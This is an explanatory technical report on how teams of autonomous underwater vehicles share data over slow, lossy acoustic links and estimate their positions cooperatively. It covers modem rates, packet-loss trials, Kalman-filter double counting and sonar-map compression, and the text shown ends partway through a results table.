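# How teams of underwater vehicles coordinate over scarce acoustic links, and how far they can depart from human approval

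## What is an underwater vehicle team, and how much can its members tell each other?

An underwater vehicle team is a group of uncrewed, self-controlled underwater craft that work together on one task. Engineers call these craft autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) and navies call them unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs); this report uses "vehicle" for both. Many look like small torpedoes. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, the Italian X300, which is 2.2 m long, weighs 29 kg, can dive to 300 m and can run for 14 hours at its top speed of 5 knots. Gliders are slower vehicles that move by changing their buoyancy and can stay at sea for weeks or months. The supervisor, who usually sits on a ship or ashore, is the person responsible for a team while it is at sea.

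Scientists want several vehicles at once because the ocean changes while they measure it. *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (Rypkema, Schmidt and Fischell, 2021) gives the example of features about a kilometre across, such as harmful algal blooms, which evolve over hours to weeks. If a single vehicle records rising temperatures as it crosses a bloom, the water may be warmer on the far side, or all of it may have warmed during the crossing. Several vehicles sampling different places at the same moment can distinguish between these explanations.

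Navies use teams for a different reason. In multistatic sonar, the sound source and the receivers are on different platforms, and each extra receiver adds another chance of picking up an echo from a submarine. *Interoperability Among Unmanned Maritime Vehicles* (Costanzi, Fenucci and colleagues, 2020) describes a NATO trial off La Spezia, Italy, in October 2017 with almost 20 nodes (platforms in the network, crewed or uncrewed). A ship and a buoy sent out pings, and two vehicles towed arrays of underwater microphones to catch the echoes. The crews could stay well away from the area that the vehicles patrolled.

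### What the water allows

Radio is nearly useless for communication between underwater vehicles. Rypkema and colleagues give its underwater range as a few tens of centimetres. Light reaches 10–20 m in typical ocean water and far less in murky coastal water, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026). Sound travels for kilometres, so vehicles exchange messages through acoustic modems, which turn digital data into sound and back.

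Sound travels through water at only about 1,500 m per second, roughly 200,000 times slower than radio in air, so a message takes two thirds of a second to cross a kilometre. In practice the delay is longer because software and modems add to it. Cosimo and colleagues measured about 1.5 s from one vehicle's software to another's when the vehicles started 960 m apart, a distance sound covers in 0.64 s.

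Messages also get lost, and how many depends heavily on where the vehicles are. On 19 November 2025, again off La Spezia, Cosimo and colleagues had one vehicle send another 100 packets of 64 bytes each. At 265 m, 78 arrived, compared with 9 at 960 m and 15 at 1,030 m. They then repeated the test with both vehicles at the depth where sound travelled slowest, in a layer that tends to trap sound and carry it further. The count rose from 9 to 15 at 960 m and from 15 to 17 at 1,030 m, which they interpret as an improvement, but fell from 78 to 35 at 265 m. They call the short-range differences negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a fall that large. With one run per distance, the rise from 15 to 17 could easily be chance. Their simulation of the day's conditions had predicted almost no loss at 500 m.

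Part of the explanation is that nobody controlled the vehicles' headings, and the modems were strongest when the vehicles lay stern to stern and weakest bow to bow. The vehicles also drifted, by an amount nobody measured. Causes like these last as long as a vehicle holds its course or depth, so losses probably come in bursts of consecutive messages, though the trial's results give only totals. To allow for such bursts, the lead vehicle at La Spezia first rose close to the surface, then descended, repeating every five seconds its order to change depth, so that a follower in an acoustic shadow would catch at least one copy.

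Losing many messages in a row disrupts coordination more than losing the same number spread out over time. Random loss of one message in ten delays some updates, but losing thirty in a row cuts a vehicle off from the team for a few minutes, and it may then be the only one that hasn't received a change of plan.

### Taking turns, and getting a message ashore

Usually only one vehicle in an area can transmit at a time. A typical modem cannot receive while it is sending, and messages that overlap at a receiver corrupt each other. The simplest remedy is to assign each vehicle its own time slot, a method called time-division multiple access (TDMA). The La Spezia trial used a repeating frame of three slots. *Robust Underwater Localization of Buoyancy Driven microFloats Using Acoustic Time-of-Flight Measurements* (2025) describes a swarm of drifting floats with $600 modems that send at most 463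 bits a second. The operators load a common schedule into every float before launch.

A slot has to last as long as the message plus the time the sound takes to reach the farthest member. In a team 1.5 km across, a 28-byte report sent at 80 bits a second lasts 2.8 s and takes another 1 s to cross the team, so each slot needs about 3.8 s and ten vehicles need 38 s for one round. A faster modem shortens the message, but the travel time shrinks only if the team stays closer together.

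A team needs a gateway to get a message out of the water. This is a buoy, surface craft or ship with an acoustic modem below the surface and a radio or satellite link above it. The 2017 trial used moored buoys and Wave Gliders, which are surface craft propelled by waves, and the research ship *Alliance* served as the command centre at the far end. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) still lists designing gateways for realistic sea states as an open problem. It also lists the lack of a good model of the delay and reliability of a path that runs partly under water.

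Modems from different makers often cannot decode each other's signals. In 2017 the engineers had to fit one gateway buoy with modems on different frequencies, plus software that translated between two vehicles' operating frameworks. JANUS, which NATO adopted as its standard STANAG 4748, addresses the incompatibility between modems. It is an open specification of how a modem turns bits into tones, and it carries 80 bits a second in its default band of 9.4–13.6 kHz. *CHAIN* describes it as a common wake-up and coordination protocol and notes that it stops short of a full network. Vehicles with no prior arrangement can make contact through JANUS, but they still need to agree on how to route messages and what to do with them. A common format also doesn't prove who sent a message. *Design and Performance Evaluation of SEANet, a Software-defined Networking Platform* (2024) reports growing support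 for JANUS among commercial modems.

### A message budget

*Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues at Brigham Young University in Utah, 2025) presents CoUGARs, a fleet of partly 3D-printed vehicles whose base design costs under $3,000. In the team experiments, a lead vehicle directs two followers. Its modem can pass only 30 bytes every 4 seconds, or 60 bits a second.

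The team uses polling instead of fixed time slots. The lead vehicle requests a status report from one follower, waits up to four seconds for a reply, then moves on to the next. The report contains the follower's estimated position and orientation, its depth, and a set of on/off flags about its condition. These fill 28 bytes, leaving two bytes for any other useful information, such as a sonar detection.

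With two followers a round takes about 8 seconds, which is comfortable. With ten, at four seconds each, it would take 40 seconds, and a vehicle at 1.5 m/s moves 60 m in that time. The lead vehicle's knowledge of each follower would always be up to 60 m out of date, before any error in the follower's own estimate of its position. That assumes every answer arrives. If only 15 in 100 did, as at 1,030 m off La Spezia, the average wait between reports from one follower would be nearly four and a half minutes, or 400 m of travel. (The modems differ, so this is an illustration and no forecast for the Utah fleet, which has worked only in fairly calm fresh water with at most three members.)

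Sending pictures is impractical. A one-megabyte sonar image would fill some 33,000 packets and occupy the channel for about 37 hours, during which nothing else could transmit. Smaller images are still slow to send. *Above and Below* (2026), a study of joint mapping by surface and underwater craft, reports a raw sonar image of 1,978 kilobits and a compressed JPEG of about 75 kilobits. At the CoUGARs rate, the raw image would take about nine hours to send and the JPEG about 21 minutes.

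Sixty bits a second is slow for a modem. *Underwater Acoustic Communication Modems* (Rao, Kumar and Kumar, 2025) reviews commercial models that run from 80 bits a second to 38.4 kilobits a second. EvoLogics lists its *S2C M HS* at up to 62.5 kilobits a second, which would send the megabyte image in about two minutes, but its operating range is 300 m. For 2,000 m, the company offers the *S2C R 42/65*, which it lists at up to 31.2 kilobits a second "in favorable conditions". Long range requires low frequencies, at which *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) puts the rate at tens to hundreds of bits a second.

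These figures are also for a single pair of modems using the channel alone. A team has to share the channel and loses time in the gaps between turns. At La Spezia, the sending vehicle took about eight and a half minutes to send 100 packets, or about 100 bits a second. At 1,030 m, 15 of the packets arrived, so the other vehicle received about 15 bits a second. The experimenters chose the sending rate, and the modems could presumably have gone faster. Still, the results suggest that the older rule of thumb in Rypkema and colleagues, 10 to 100 bits a second, remains a sensible planning figure for a team spread over a kilometre or more, even if the modem's advertised rate is higher.

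Transmitting also uses energy. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* puts a modem's power use at 10–100 watts while it transmits. The X300's 1,200 watt-hour battery lasts 14 hours at top speed, so the whole vehicle draws about 86 watts on average. A powerful modem transmitting constantly could therefore draw as much as everything else on board.

### Two links, and three ways to organise a team

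So far, "the link" has meant the link between vehicles. A second link connects the team to its supervisor, and either link can work while the other fails.

Rypkema and colleagues describe three gliders in Monterey Bay in 2003 that could communicate with a central computer but not with each other under water. They surfaced every two hours to contact the computer, which worked out new waypoints and sent them back. In the opposite case, a submerged team's gateway has failed or drifted out of range. The vehicles can still share positions and redistribute tasks, but the supervisor knows only what was in the reports that arrived before the link was lost.

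At La Spezia, the supervisor link was the tighter of the two constraints. An operator on the support ship followed the acoustic traffic through a floating X300, which served as a gateway and connected to the ship by Wi-Fi. The range of the Wi-Fi, along with safety concerns, limited how far apart the vehicles could go. The operator also had to decide when the first 100 packets were over before starting the next phase, which meant waiting for the hundredth packet or, if it never came, until the expected time had safely passed.

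The CoUGARs operator has fewer options. A fixed acoustic beacon in the water sends each vehicle's status to a screen, and the operator can send back only a command to abort the mission, though Durrant and colleagues plan to add others. That command has to travel through the same water as the team's polling. An acoustic supervisor link therefore has a separate purpose from the team's own link, but the same causes can make both fail at once.

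How a team coordinates determines what it needs from each link. Under central coordination, one computer or operator outside the team plans for everyone, as with the Monterey gliders. The vehicles need no link to each other, but the plan can change only when they are in contact with the centre. Rypkema and colleagues built a version that works under water, in which a beacon broadcasts one of four signals every second. Each vehicle works out its own position relative to the beacon, and the signal determines what it does next. Any number of vehicles can listen because none has to reply, but the operator therefore learns nothing from them by this route. In a leader-based team, one vehicle collects reports or issues instructions, like the lead vehicle in Utah or the one that chose the depth at La Spezia. This keeps the traffic simple, but the links to that vehicle limit how well informed the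 team can be. In a decentralised team, each vehicle exchanges messages with its neighbours and they agree on what to do. The 2017 NATO trial tested this for sharing out submarine-hunting tasks, using auctions that needed only local exchanges, because the organisers judged central monitoring of the whole network infeasible over the acoustic channel. These three arrangements describe how information flows, not who in the team has the authority to decide.

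## How do submerged vehicles keep track of where they are?

A sonar detection or status report is of little use to the rest of a team unless the position attached to it is roughly right. GPS signals do not penetrate seawater, so a submerged vehicle has to estimate its own position. A pressure sensor measures depth directly, but horizontal position is harder to determine. Teams estimate it by combining measurements from each vehicle's motion sensors with the distances between vehicles, which they calculate from the travel time of their acoustic messages.

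### Dead reckoning and its drift

Between outside position fixes, a vehicle relies on dead reckoning. It multiplies its speed by the elapsed time to estimate how far it has travelled, then adds that distance, in the direction of its heading, to its last estimated position. Small errors in speed and heading accumulate, so the position error grows until an outside measurement corrects it.

The usual speed sensor is a Doppler velocity log, which bounces sound off the seabed and measures the change in its pitch. The best systems combine this log with fibre-optic gyroscopes, and Tesei, Micheli and colleagues, in *An acoustic-based approach for real-time deep-water navigation of an AUV*, put the error at as little as 0.1% of the distance travelled, or 10 m after 10 km. But many logs lose the seabed at a height of around 200 m. Above that, they can measure only speed through the water, so an uncorrected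 current of 0.2 m/s would put the vehicle's estimate of its position off by 720 m in an hour.

Surfacing for a GPS fix removes the accumulated error. Bahr, Walter and Leonard point out in *Consistent Cooperative Localization* that surfacing also uses energy and can reveal a military vehicle. They want one vehicle to surface and the many that stay submerged to benefit from its fix.

### From travel time to distance

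The simplest way to measure the distance between two vehicles is to time a signal's round trip, which works even if their clocks disagree. One vehicle sends a request and the other replies after a known delay. The first subtracts that delay from the total time and multiplies half of the result by the speed of sound. If the reply arrives 1.5 s after the request and the delay was 0.5 s, the sound travelled for 1 s in total, so at 1,500 m/s the vehicles are 750 m apart.

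The drawback of round-trip ranging is that each distance takes two transmissions, and only the vehicle that starts the exchange gets the result. *Cooperative navigation of AUVs via acoustic communication networking* (Allotta, Caiti and colleagues, 2016) describes its use with the Italian Typhoon vehicles. A leader at the surface pings every other node in turn, using a device that measures direction as well as distance. In a 2013 trial in the harbour at La Spezia, one full round of the network took 90 s.

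One-way ranging needs synchronised clocks, so the vehicles set theirs to GPS time at the surface. Each message includes its sending time, or the receiver infers it from the message's time slot. The receiver subtracts the sending time from the arrival time and multiplies the result by the speed of sound to get its distance from the sender. Every vehicle that receives the message can do this, so one transmission is enough for all of them.

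Each millisecond of clock drift causes a range error of 1.5 m. Walls and Eustice (2015), in *An Origin State Method for Communication Constrained Cooperative Localization*, used oscillators that drift by about 1 ms in 14 hours, which is tolerable for a day's work. They also cite a chip-scale atomic clock that drifts by less than 1 ms in 5,000 hours and draws 120 milliwatts. Range also depends on the assumed speed of sound, and a 1% error in that value makes a 500 m range wrong by 5 m.

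If the vehicles' clocks are synchronised, a leader that knows its position accurately can act as a moving beacon for the team. Each of its messages contains its position and depth. A follower computes its distance from the leader using the message's travel time, converts this to a horizontal distance by Pythagoras (a 500 m slant range with a 100 m difference in depth gives 490 m), and corrects its own position. The beacon that Rypkema and colleagues built, described above, also relies on synchronised clocks, but their vehicles measure the direction of the sound as well, so they learn much more about their position from a single signal than they would from distance alone.

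### What one range is worth

Suppose a follower's estimated position has a standard deviation of 10 m both east–west and north–south, so on each axis the true position is within 10 m of the estimate about two thirds of the time. The leader appears to be 500 m due east, and its position has a standard deviation of 3 m on each axis. The travel time gives a distance of 492 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m.

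Most of these systems use some form of Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with the current estimate and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The filter expresses uncertainty as a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

1. The predicted distance was 500 m and the measured distance is 492 m, a discrepancy of 8 m.
2. The follower's error, the leader's error and the timing error could all have contributed, so the variance of the discrepancy is 100 + 9 + 1 = 110.
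3. The follower's share of that is 100/110, or 0.91, so the filter moves its position 7.3 m east.
4. The follower's east–west variance falls to 100 − 100²/110 = 9.1, a standard deviation of 3.0 m.

The north–south standard deviation is still 10 m. If the follower were 10 m further north, its distance from the leader would be 500.1 m instead of 500 m, a difference far too small to detect. The range measurement has therefore reduced a circle of uncertainty to a narrow ellipse whose long axis is perpendicular to the line to the leader. A second range from a vehicle to the north or south would shorten that axis.

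In Walls and Eustice's field trials, when the leader's path kept crossing the follower's, the follower's position estimates came close to those from a network of three fixed beacons. The follower received at most one range measurement a minute from the leader, whereas the beacons could supply six a minute. When the leader trailed behind on the same north–south lines, its ranges limited the follower's east–west uncertainty less effectively.

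### Double counting

The calculation above assumed that the two vehicles' errors were unrelated, which is no longer true once the follower has used the range. Its east–west position estimate now depends almost entirely on the leader's, and the correlation between their errors is 0.90. If the leader's estimate is 3 m too far east, the follower's is probably too far east as well.

Now suppose the follower broadcasts its improved position, and the leader measures the range back with the same 1 m accuracy. If the leader's filter treats the follower's estimate as independent, it cuts the leader's east–west standard deviation from 3.0 m to 2.2 m. The correct figure is 2.96 m, because most of the information in the follower's estimate came from the leader. Engineers call this error double counting. If the vehicles keep exchanging estimates this way, the stated uncertainty keeps shrinking even though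 the real error does not.

Bahr and colleagues simulated the effect with three vehicles that took turns broadcasting and never got a GPS fix. After 2,000 s with an ordinary Kalman filter, all three true positions lay outside the region that should have contained them more than 99% of the time. The errors were modest, but they grew while the vehicles' estimated uncertainty stayed constant. A filter that underestimates its uncertainty is liable to reject a good measurement as a mistake.

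The Typhoon scheme seems open to the same problem. The leader sends a follower its corrected position, the follower combines this with its own estimate and sends the result back, and the leader corrects its records again. Allotta and colleagues' equations treat the noise in each returned estimate as independent, with no term for the history it shares with the leader's estimate. They report errors of a few metres after running the filter on recorded data from two sea trials. That is a good result for cheap sensors, but it doesn't show whether the filter's stated uncertainty was realistic.

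In Bahr and colleagues' own solution, each vehicle runs several filters side by side, one for each combination of teammates whose information its estimate might contain. One filter uses only the vehicle's own sensors, another adds information from vehicle 2, another adds information from vehicles 2 and 3, and so on. Each vehicle broadcasts all of these estimates with a table of which vehicles contributed to each and when. The receiver can then choose estimates that don't already contain its own information, and among the permitted combinations it keeps the one with the smallest uncertainty.

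In the same simulation, the true positions stayed within the stated bounds when this method was used. The average error was slightly larger than with the ordinary filter because the method skips some updates that would have improved the estimates.

This method makes messages larger. Four vehicles need up to eight filters each, which take up 80 bytes at the paper's figure of about 10 bytes a filter. Bahr and colleagues say that the volume grows with the square of the number of contributors and that a 10-kilobyte packet could hold the data for 30. That seems inconsistent with their own description, in which every combination has a filter, so each extra vehicle doubles the number of filters. Ten vehicles would need 512 filters each, or about 5 kilobytes per broadcast, which would take nearly seven minutes to send at 100 bits a second. Bahr and colleagues suggest capping the total by dropping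 the teammate that contributes least.

Covariance intersection avoids the bookkeeping by assuming that the correlation is unknown and might be bad. Given two estimates of the same position with covariances A and B, it computes a combined covariance

P = (ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹)⁻¹

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make P as small as possible. An ordinary filter would add the two inverses in full. Because the weights here sum to one, the same information can't count twice. Two estimates that are each good to 3 m on both axes combine to give 3 m, which is no improvement at all. The method gains something only when the estimates are good in different directions. If one has standard deviations of 10 m and 3 m and the other 3 m and 10 m, the result is 4.1 m on each axis, compared with 2.9 m if they really were independent.

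Covariance intersection wastes useful information when the estimates are less correlated than the method allows for. A more basic problem under water is that the standard method combines complete position estimates, and a range without a direction doesn't provide one.

### Exact methods that survive lost messages

Another way to prevent double counting is to send information only from leader to followers. This removes the loop, but a follower can still become overconfident. If the leader's position estimate has drifted 5 m east, every report it sends will be about 5 m too far east, and the follower may wrongly treat ten such reports as independent evidence. (A leader at the surface with continuous GPS largely avoids this because its errors don't accumulate.) To combine the reports correctly, the follower has to work out how the leader's successive positions relate to each other, even though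 half or more of the messages may never arrive.

The origin state method of Walls and Eustice solves this with packets of fixed size:

1. The leader keeps an estimate of where it was at each transmission, and designates one of these past positions as the origin.
2. Each packet describes the origin and the current position together, including how their errors are related. It also contains the index numbers of both.
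3. A follower that has the origin and some later position can work out the link from that later position to the new one, regardless of how many packets it missed in between.
4. It adds this link and the newly measured range to its own filter.
5. From time to time the leader moves the origin forward, because the calculation in step 3 involves dividing by a quantity that shrinks as the origin gets older, until rounding errors take over.

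Step 3 is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose the origin is the leader's position at report 1. The follower received report 3, which put the leader 200 m from the origin with a variance of 2, but missed reports 4, 5 and 6. Report 7 puts the leader 600 m from the origin with a variance of 6. By subtraction, the follower finds that the leader moved 400 m between reports 3 and 7, with a variance of 4. The follower loses only the leader's exact positions at the times of the missing reports. The real calculation uses matrices, since a GPS fix along the way also improves the estimate of where the origin was.

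Because a follower might miss every packet around the time the origin moves, each message also contains a backup packet that links the previous origin to the new one, and usually a third that goes back further. If all of these fail, the follower can request a recovery packet.

Walls and Eustice ran seven trials, totaling more than 12 hours, with one vehicle as the leader and a second vehicle and a support boat as followers. The leader transmitted about once a minute, averaging roughly 25 bits a second, and the followers received between 32% and 63% of its messages. In the first trial the experimenters moved the origin unusually often to force failures, and the followers recovered from all four. In the remaining 11 hours neither follower needed a recovery packet. They used the main packet 554 times, the first backup 62 times and the second backup twice.

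The followers' reconstruction of the leader's path stayed within a millimetre of the leader's own version. This measures agreement with what a central computer would have calculated from the same data, not how close either version was to the true position. It does show that packet loss on this scale need not damage the calculation. The messages are fairly large, though. Each packet takes 60 bytes and a full message takes 192, which would need seven of the 30-byte packets that the Utah fleet's modems can send.

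The method also depends on the leader never using the followers' information, so it is not enough for a team in which every vehicle measures its distance to every other. In *Decentralized Cooperative Trajectory Estimation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Paull, Seto and Leonard first consider the obvious solution of having every vehicle send all its raw sensor data. They put this at 21.6 kilobits per transmission for three vehicles, and the backlog grows without limit when messages fail.

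Their alternative rests on the observation that a vehicle needs its teammates' positions only at the moments when they exchanged messages. What happened in between can be condensed into one displacement and its uncertainty. For each teammate, the sender includes:

- its displacement since it last received a message from that teammate
- its displacement since its own last message that the teammate is confirmed to have received
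- the range it measured at the last reception, with the depth
- one bit to acknowledge reception.

The sender includes its latest GPS fix if it has a new one. If a message fails, the next displacement covers a longer period but takes up the same space. If a message arrives but its acknowledgement is lost, the sender starts the next displacement from an older point than necessary, and the receiver subtracts the part it already has, much as in the origin state method.

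Packets therefore grow in proportion to the size of the team, rather than doubling with each added vehicle, and packet loss doesn't enlarge them. Ten vehicles would still need up to 18 displacements per message. At 10 bytes each, that is 180 bytes, which would take about 14 s to send at 100 bits a second, so a full round of ten turns would take well over two minutes. The time for a round grows with the square of the team size, because a larger team needs both longer messages and more turns.

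The evidence for this method is weaker than for Walls and Eustice's. Paull and colleagues replayed real navigation data from several runs of a vehicle in Nova Scotia as if the runs had happened at the same time, and simulated the ranges and messages. With only 20% of messages arriving, the calculated uncertainty was still clearly lower than with none. When one vehicle surfaced for GPS, a second that stayed submerged got most of the benefit. Both results are based on uncertainty calculated by the filter, not on errors measured against a known position.

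Neither method can replace position fixes from outside the team. Ranges between vehicles show the team's shape, but they don't change if the whole team drifts together. Paull and colleagues explain that cooperation slows the growth of uncertainty, with diminishing returns as the team gets larger. To stop the growth, at least one vehicle has to get its position from GPS, a beacon or a recognisable feature on the seabed.

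### The 2017 trial off Iceland

Tesei and colleagues tested cooperative navigation during Dynamic Mongoose, a NATO anti-submarine exercise off the south coast of Iceland in June and July 2017. Their filter estimates the current as well as the vehicle's position, so dead reckoning through the water stays usable when fixes are scarce. It uses three kinds of acoustic measurement: position fixes from a high-accuracy system on the research ship *Alliance*, directions to other nodes, and round-trip ranges. The ship's fixes are by far the most informative, but the ship had to stay within 2 km of the vehicles to provide them, which a navy would rather avoid.

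The experimenters selected for detailed analysis a mission on 5 July by a vehicle called *Groucho*, supported by the ship and one gateway buoy. *Groucho* travelled about 16 km at a depth of 80 m in just under four and a half hours. For parts of the route, lasting up to about an hour, they withheld the ship's fixes from the filter to imitate a mission without a dedicated ship. The water was only about 130 m deep, so *Groucho* could measure its speed over the seabed. They withheld these measurements from the filter too, and used them to construct a reference path.

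Accuracy got worse when the ship's fixes stopped, but Tesei and colleagues conclude that the directions and ranges limited the drift enough to keep the estimate reliable. The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because the reference path came from the vehicle's own instruments. Even at the best-case drift of 0.1%, that path could be 16 m out after 16 km without correction. There was also no independent measurement of the current to compare with the filter's estimate. Still, the vehicles did navigate for an entire day of the exercise without a GPS fix, steering by the filter's estimates for up to about 11 hours at a stretch.

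### Late measurements and wrong ones

A position fix from the ship was always out of date when it reached *Groucho*, because the ship had to make the measurement, wait for its time slot and send the result through the water. *Groucho* averaged about 1 m/s, so a fix that arrived 20 s late would show where it had been about 20 m earlier.

The filter deals with this by going back. It stores its past estimates, along with every measurement and input, each with a timestamp. When a fix from 10:00:00 arrives at 10:00:20, the filter deletes all the estimates it made after 10:00:00, inserts the fix at the right moment, and recomputes everything since then from the stored data. The new estimate for 10:00:20 is what it would have been if the fix had arrived instantly. (The deleted estimates are the ones the vehicle actually steered by, which matters to anyone who later wants to reconstruct its decisions.)

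Recent simulations suggest that accounting for the delay in position fixes can more than halve the average error. *Compressed delayed-information projection for underwater navigation under acoustic measurement latency* (Li, López-Benítez and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of handling fixes that arrived 1.5 s late, using 154 recordings of a simulated vehicle. Treating each fix as current gave an average error of 1.06 m, while recomputing from the start of the mission gave 0.45 m. With a 10 s delay, tested on 30 of the recordings, the errors were 4.35 m and 0.63 m respectively.

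With a 1.5 s delay, Li and colleagues' own method had an error of 0.46 m, within a centimetre of full recomputation. With a 10 s delay, it came within 5 cm. The method saves a snapshot of the estimate at the time of each measurement, then tracks how the error in the current estimate relates to the error in the snapshot. When the fix arrives, the filter compares it with the snapshot and applies the appropriate share of the correction to the current estimate, without repeating the steps in between. This took 99% less computing time than recomputing from the start. The reduction would be smaller compared with a filter like the one used off Iceland, which recomputes only from the time of the late measurement, but Li and colleagues didn't test that comparison. Their simulation also used fixed delays and synthetic position fixes, and didn't include an acoustic channel.

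Some measurements are wrong, for example because the sound bounced off the surface on its way to the receiver. Tesei and colleagues' filter screens each measurement by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the difference between the measured and predicted values divided by the standard deviation of that difference, as calculated from the stated uncertainties. In the earlier example, the variance of the difference was 110, so the standard deviation was 10.5 m. The 8 m difference therefore scores 0.8, which is normal. A measured range of 560 m would score 5.7, and any sensible threshold would exclude it. For measurements with several components, the same calculation uses the full covariance. The NATO team set a separate threshold for each sensor, using years of data from the team's own trials.

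The ship ran the same test on its fixes before sending them, so that bad ones didn't take up time on the acoustic channel. This precaution takes little effort, and other teams could copy it.

The test is reliable only if the stated uncertainty is accurate, and double counting makes that uncertainty too small. Suppose the follower's true east–west standard deviation is 10 m, but repeated exchanges have reduced the stated value to 2 m. A correct range that differs from the prediction by 15 m should score 1.4 and pass a threshold of 3. With the stated value it scores 4.0, so the filter would reject a measurement that could have corrected its estimate. The test also offers little protection against a deliberately false range that is close to the prediction.

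### Moving to keep the error small

A range measurement improves a position estimate only along the line between the two vehicles, so a team can navigate better by choosing where its members go. *CONSORT* (Zhang, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2026) plans routes for a main vehicle that has to reach a goal and a support vehicle whose only job is to help it arrive with a sufficiently certain position estimate. The support vehicle might detour to a landmark whose location is known, correct its own estimate there, and return within range to improve the main vehicle's estimate. The main vehicle can then take a more direct path.

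The planner searches for both vehicles' routes together on a hexagonal grid, predicts how each vehicle's uncertainty would change along them, and then smooths the best pair into curves. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four simpler planners in 50 random simulated scenarios, with goals 600–900 m away and landmarks well off the direct line. They required the main vehicle to arrive with at most half the uncertainty it would have had alone. Their planner achieved this in 80% of scenarios, compared with 54% for the best alternative. In a more detailed marine simulation that used a separately developed navigation filter, the final uncertainty was within 6% of the prediction.

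Teams that rely on acoustic links will probably benefit less, because the planner assumes better communication than they can count on. It has the vehicles share estimates every 100 m and combines them by covariance intersection, as if each exchange supplied a complete position and not just a range. It also assumes that the quality of an exchange falls smoothly with distance and that no messages are lost at random. Off La Spezia, 22 of 100 messages failed at 265 m, within the 300 m communication range that Zhang and colleagues assume. If the exchange after the support vehicle's detour to the landmark fails, the main vehicle arrives with the uncertainty that the detour was supposed to remove.

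## How can vehicles share a map they cannot afford to send?

A vehicle can use a recognisable feature on the seabed to correct its estimated position, but only if it already knows where the feature is. If nobody has surveyed the area, the vehicle can map such features itself and correct its estimated path whenever it returns to one. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

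Suppose a vehicle passes a pier piling, travels a 1 km loop and returns to the same piling. Its dead reckoning now puts the piling 12 m east of its first position. Pilings don't move, so the 12 m must be drift. If the drift built up evenly, the vehicle should shift the end of its path 12 m west and the halfway point 6 m west, along with everything it mapped from each point. This kind of match is called a loop closure. In practice, the software stores the path as a chain of positions joined by measured displacements, adds the loop closure as another link, and computes the positions that best fit all the links.

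The same thing works across vehicles. If one vehicle recognises a piling that another mapped an hour earlier, the match ties their two paths together. Unlike ranging, this doesn't require a clear acoustic path between the vehicles at that moment, but they still have to send data over the acoustic link to compare what their sonars recorded.

### What a map costs to send

Most of a sonar image is background, so mapping software usually keeps only the echoes that stand out and stores them as a point cloud, a set of points on a flat plan. *DRACo-SLAM* (McConnell, Huang and colleagues, 2022) measured the size of several such formats, and *DRACo-SLAM2* (Huang, McConnell and colleagues, 2025) added a map of whole objects. A team can also send only landmarks, the estimated positions of individual objects. *Communication-Constrained Multi-AUV Cooperative SLAM* (Paull, Huang and colleagues, 2015) limited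 its landmark packets to 192 bytes. The table gives sizes and sending times at the planning rate of 100 bits a second. The sizes are averages, except for the 192-byte maximum.

| What the vehicle sends | Kilobits | Time at 100 bits/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sonar image | 1,978 | 5.5 hours | *Above and Below* |
| Visual features of the image (KAZE method) | 116 | 19 minutes | McConnell and colleagues |
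| JPEG image | 75 | 13 minutes | *Above and Below* |
| Coordinates of each strong echo | 14.3 | 2.4 minutes | *Above and Below* |
| Point cloud | 9.1 | 91 seconds | McConnell and colleagues |
| Echoes grouped into rectangles | 5.6 | 56 seconds | *Above and Below* |
| Point cloud rounded to a 25 cm grid | 2.3 | 23 seconds | McConnell and colleagues |
| Landmarks and vehicle position (maximum) | 1.5 | 15 seconds | Paull and colleagues |
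| Object map | 1.35 | 14 seconds | Huang and colleagues |
| Scene descriptor | 0.13 | 1.3 seconds | McConnell and colleagues |

The sizes come from different places, so small differences between rows mean little. The 25 cm grid, for instance, averaged 2.3 kilobits in one set of recordings and 1.1 in another.

In *Above and Below*, each vehicle stored a new sonar view about every 5.5 s. At 100 bits a second, the channel carries about 550 bits in that time, or some 180 bits per vehicle for a team of three. Of the formats in the table, only the scene descriptor would fit, leaving about 50 bits for the vehicle's position. Navies also have reason to send little because an adversary can detect the vehicles by their transmissions (Hilger, 2014, *Acoustic Communications Considerations for Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*).

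### Descriptors first, details on request

DRACo-SLAM, developed at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, sends a tiny summary of every view and larger data only when two views might match:

1. A vehicle turns its latest sonar view into a point cloud, with about 139 points on average.
2. It counts how many points lie at each distance from the sonar. This list of counts is the scene descriptor. It ignores direction, so turning the vehicle on the spot should change it little.
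3. The vehicle broadcasts the descriptor with its own estimated position.
4. Each receiver compares the descriptor with those of its own views. If one is similar enough, it requests the point cloud.
5. The receiver discards pairs that are obviously different, for example because one cloud has more than twice as many points as the other.
6. For the remaining pairs, it searches for the shift and rotation that best lay one cloud over the other. At least 55% of the points must then have a neighbour within half a metre.
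7. It tests the surviving matches against each other, keeps the largest set that agree, and adds them to its map.
8. It broadcasts the accepted matches, and any vehicle whose past positions change significantly as a result sends them again.

Step 7, called pairwise consistent measurement set maximisation, compares matches with each other, so it cannot check a single match. Each match implies how one vehicle's map lies relative to the other's. Suppose, ignoring rotation, that the first match puts vehicle B's map 40 m east of vehicle A's, the second 41 m east, and the third 12 m west. Drift between the first two matches could explain the 1 m difference, so the software keeps both and drops the third.

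McConnell and colleagues tried this on recordings from two marinas in New York. They replayed separate runs at the same time, so the software treated them as a team. At one site, two vehicles crossed paths once, and at the other, three travelled in similar directions. Each result is an average of ten trials.

| Version | Two vehicles: error | Two vehicles: traffic | Three vehicles: error | Three vehicles: traffic |
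|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the consistency test | 2.36 m | not reported | 2.09 m | not reported |
| With the consistency test | 1.92 m | 338 bits/s | 1.17 m | 3,177 bits/s |
| Full system, with compressed point clouds | 2.63 m | 161 bits/s | 1.44 m | 1,245 bits/s |
| Uncompressed, without re-sent positions | 7.25 m | 214 bits/s | 3.09 m | 2,127 bits/s |

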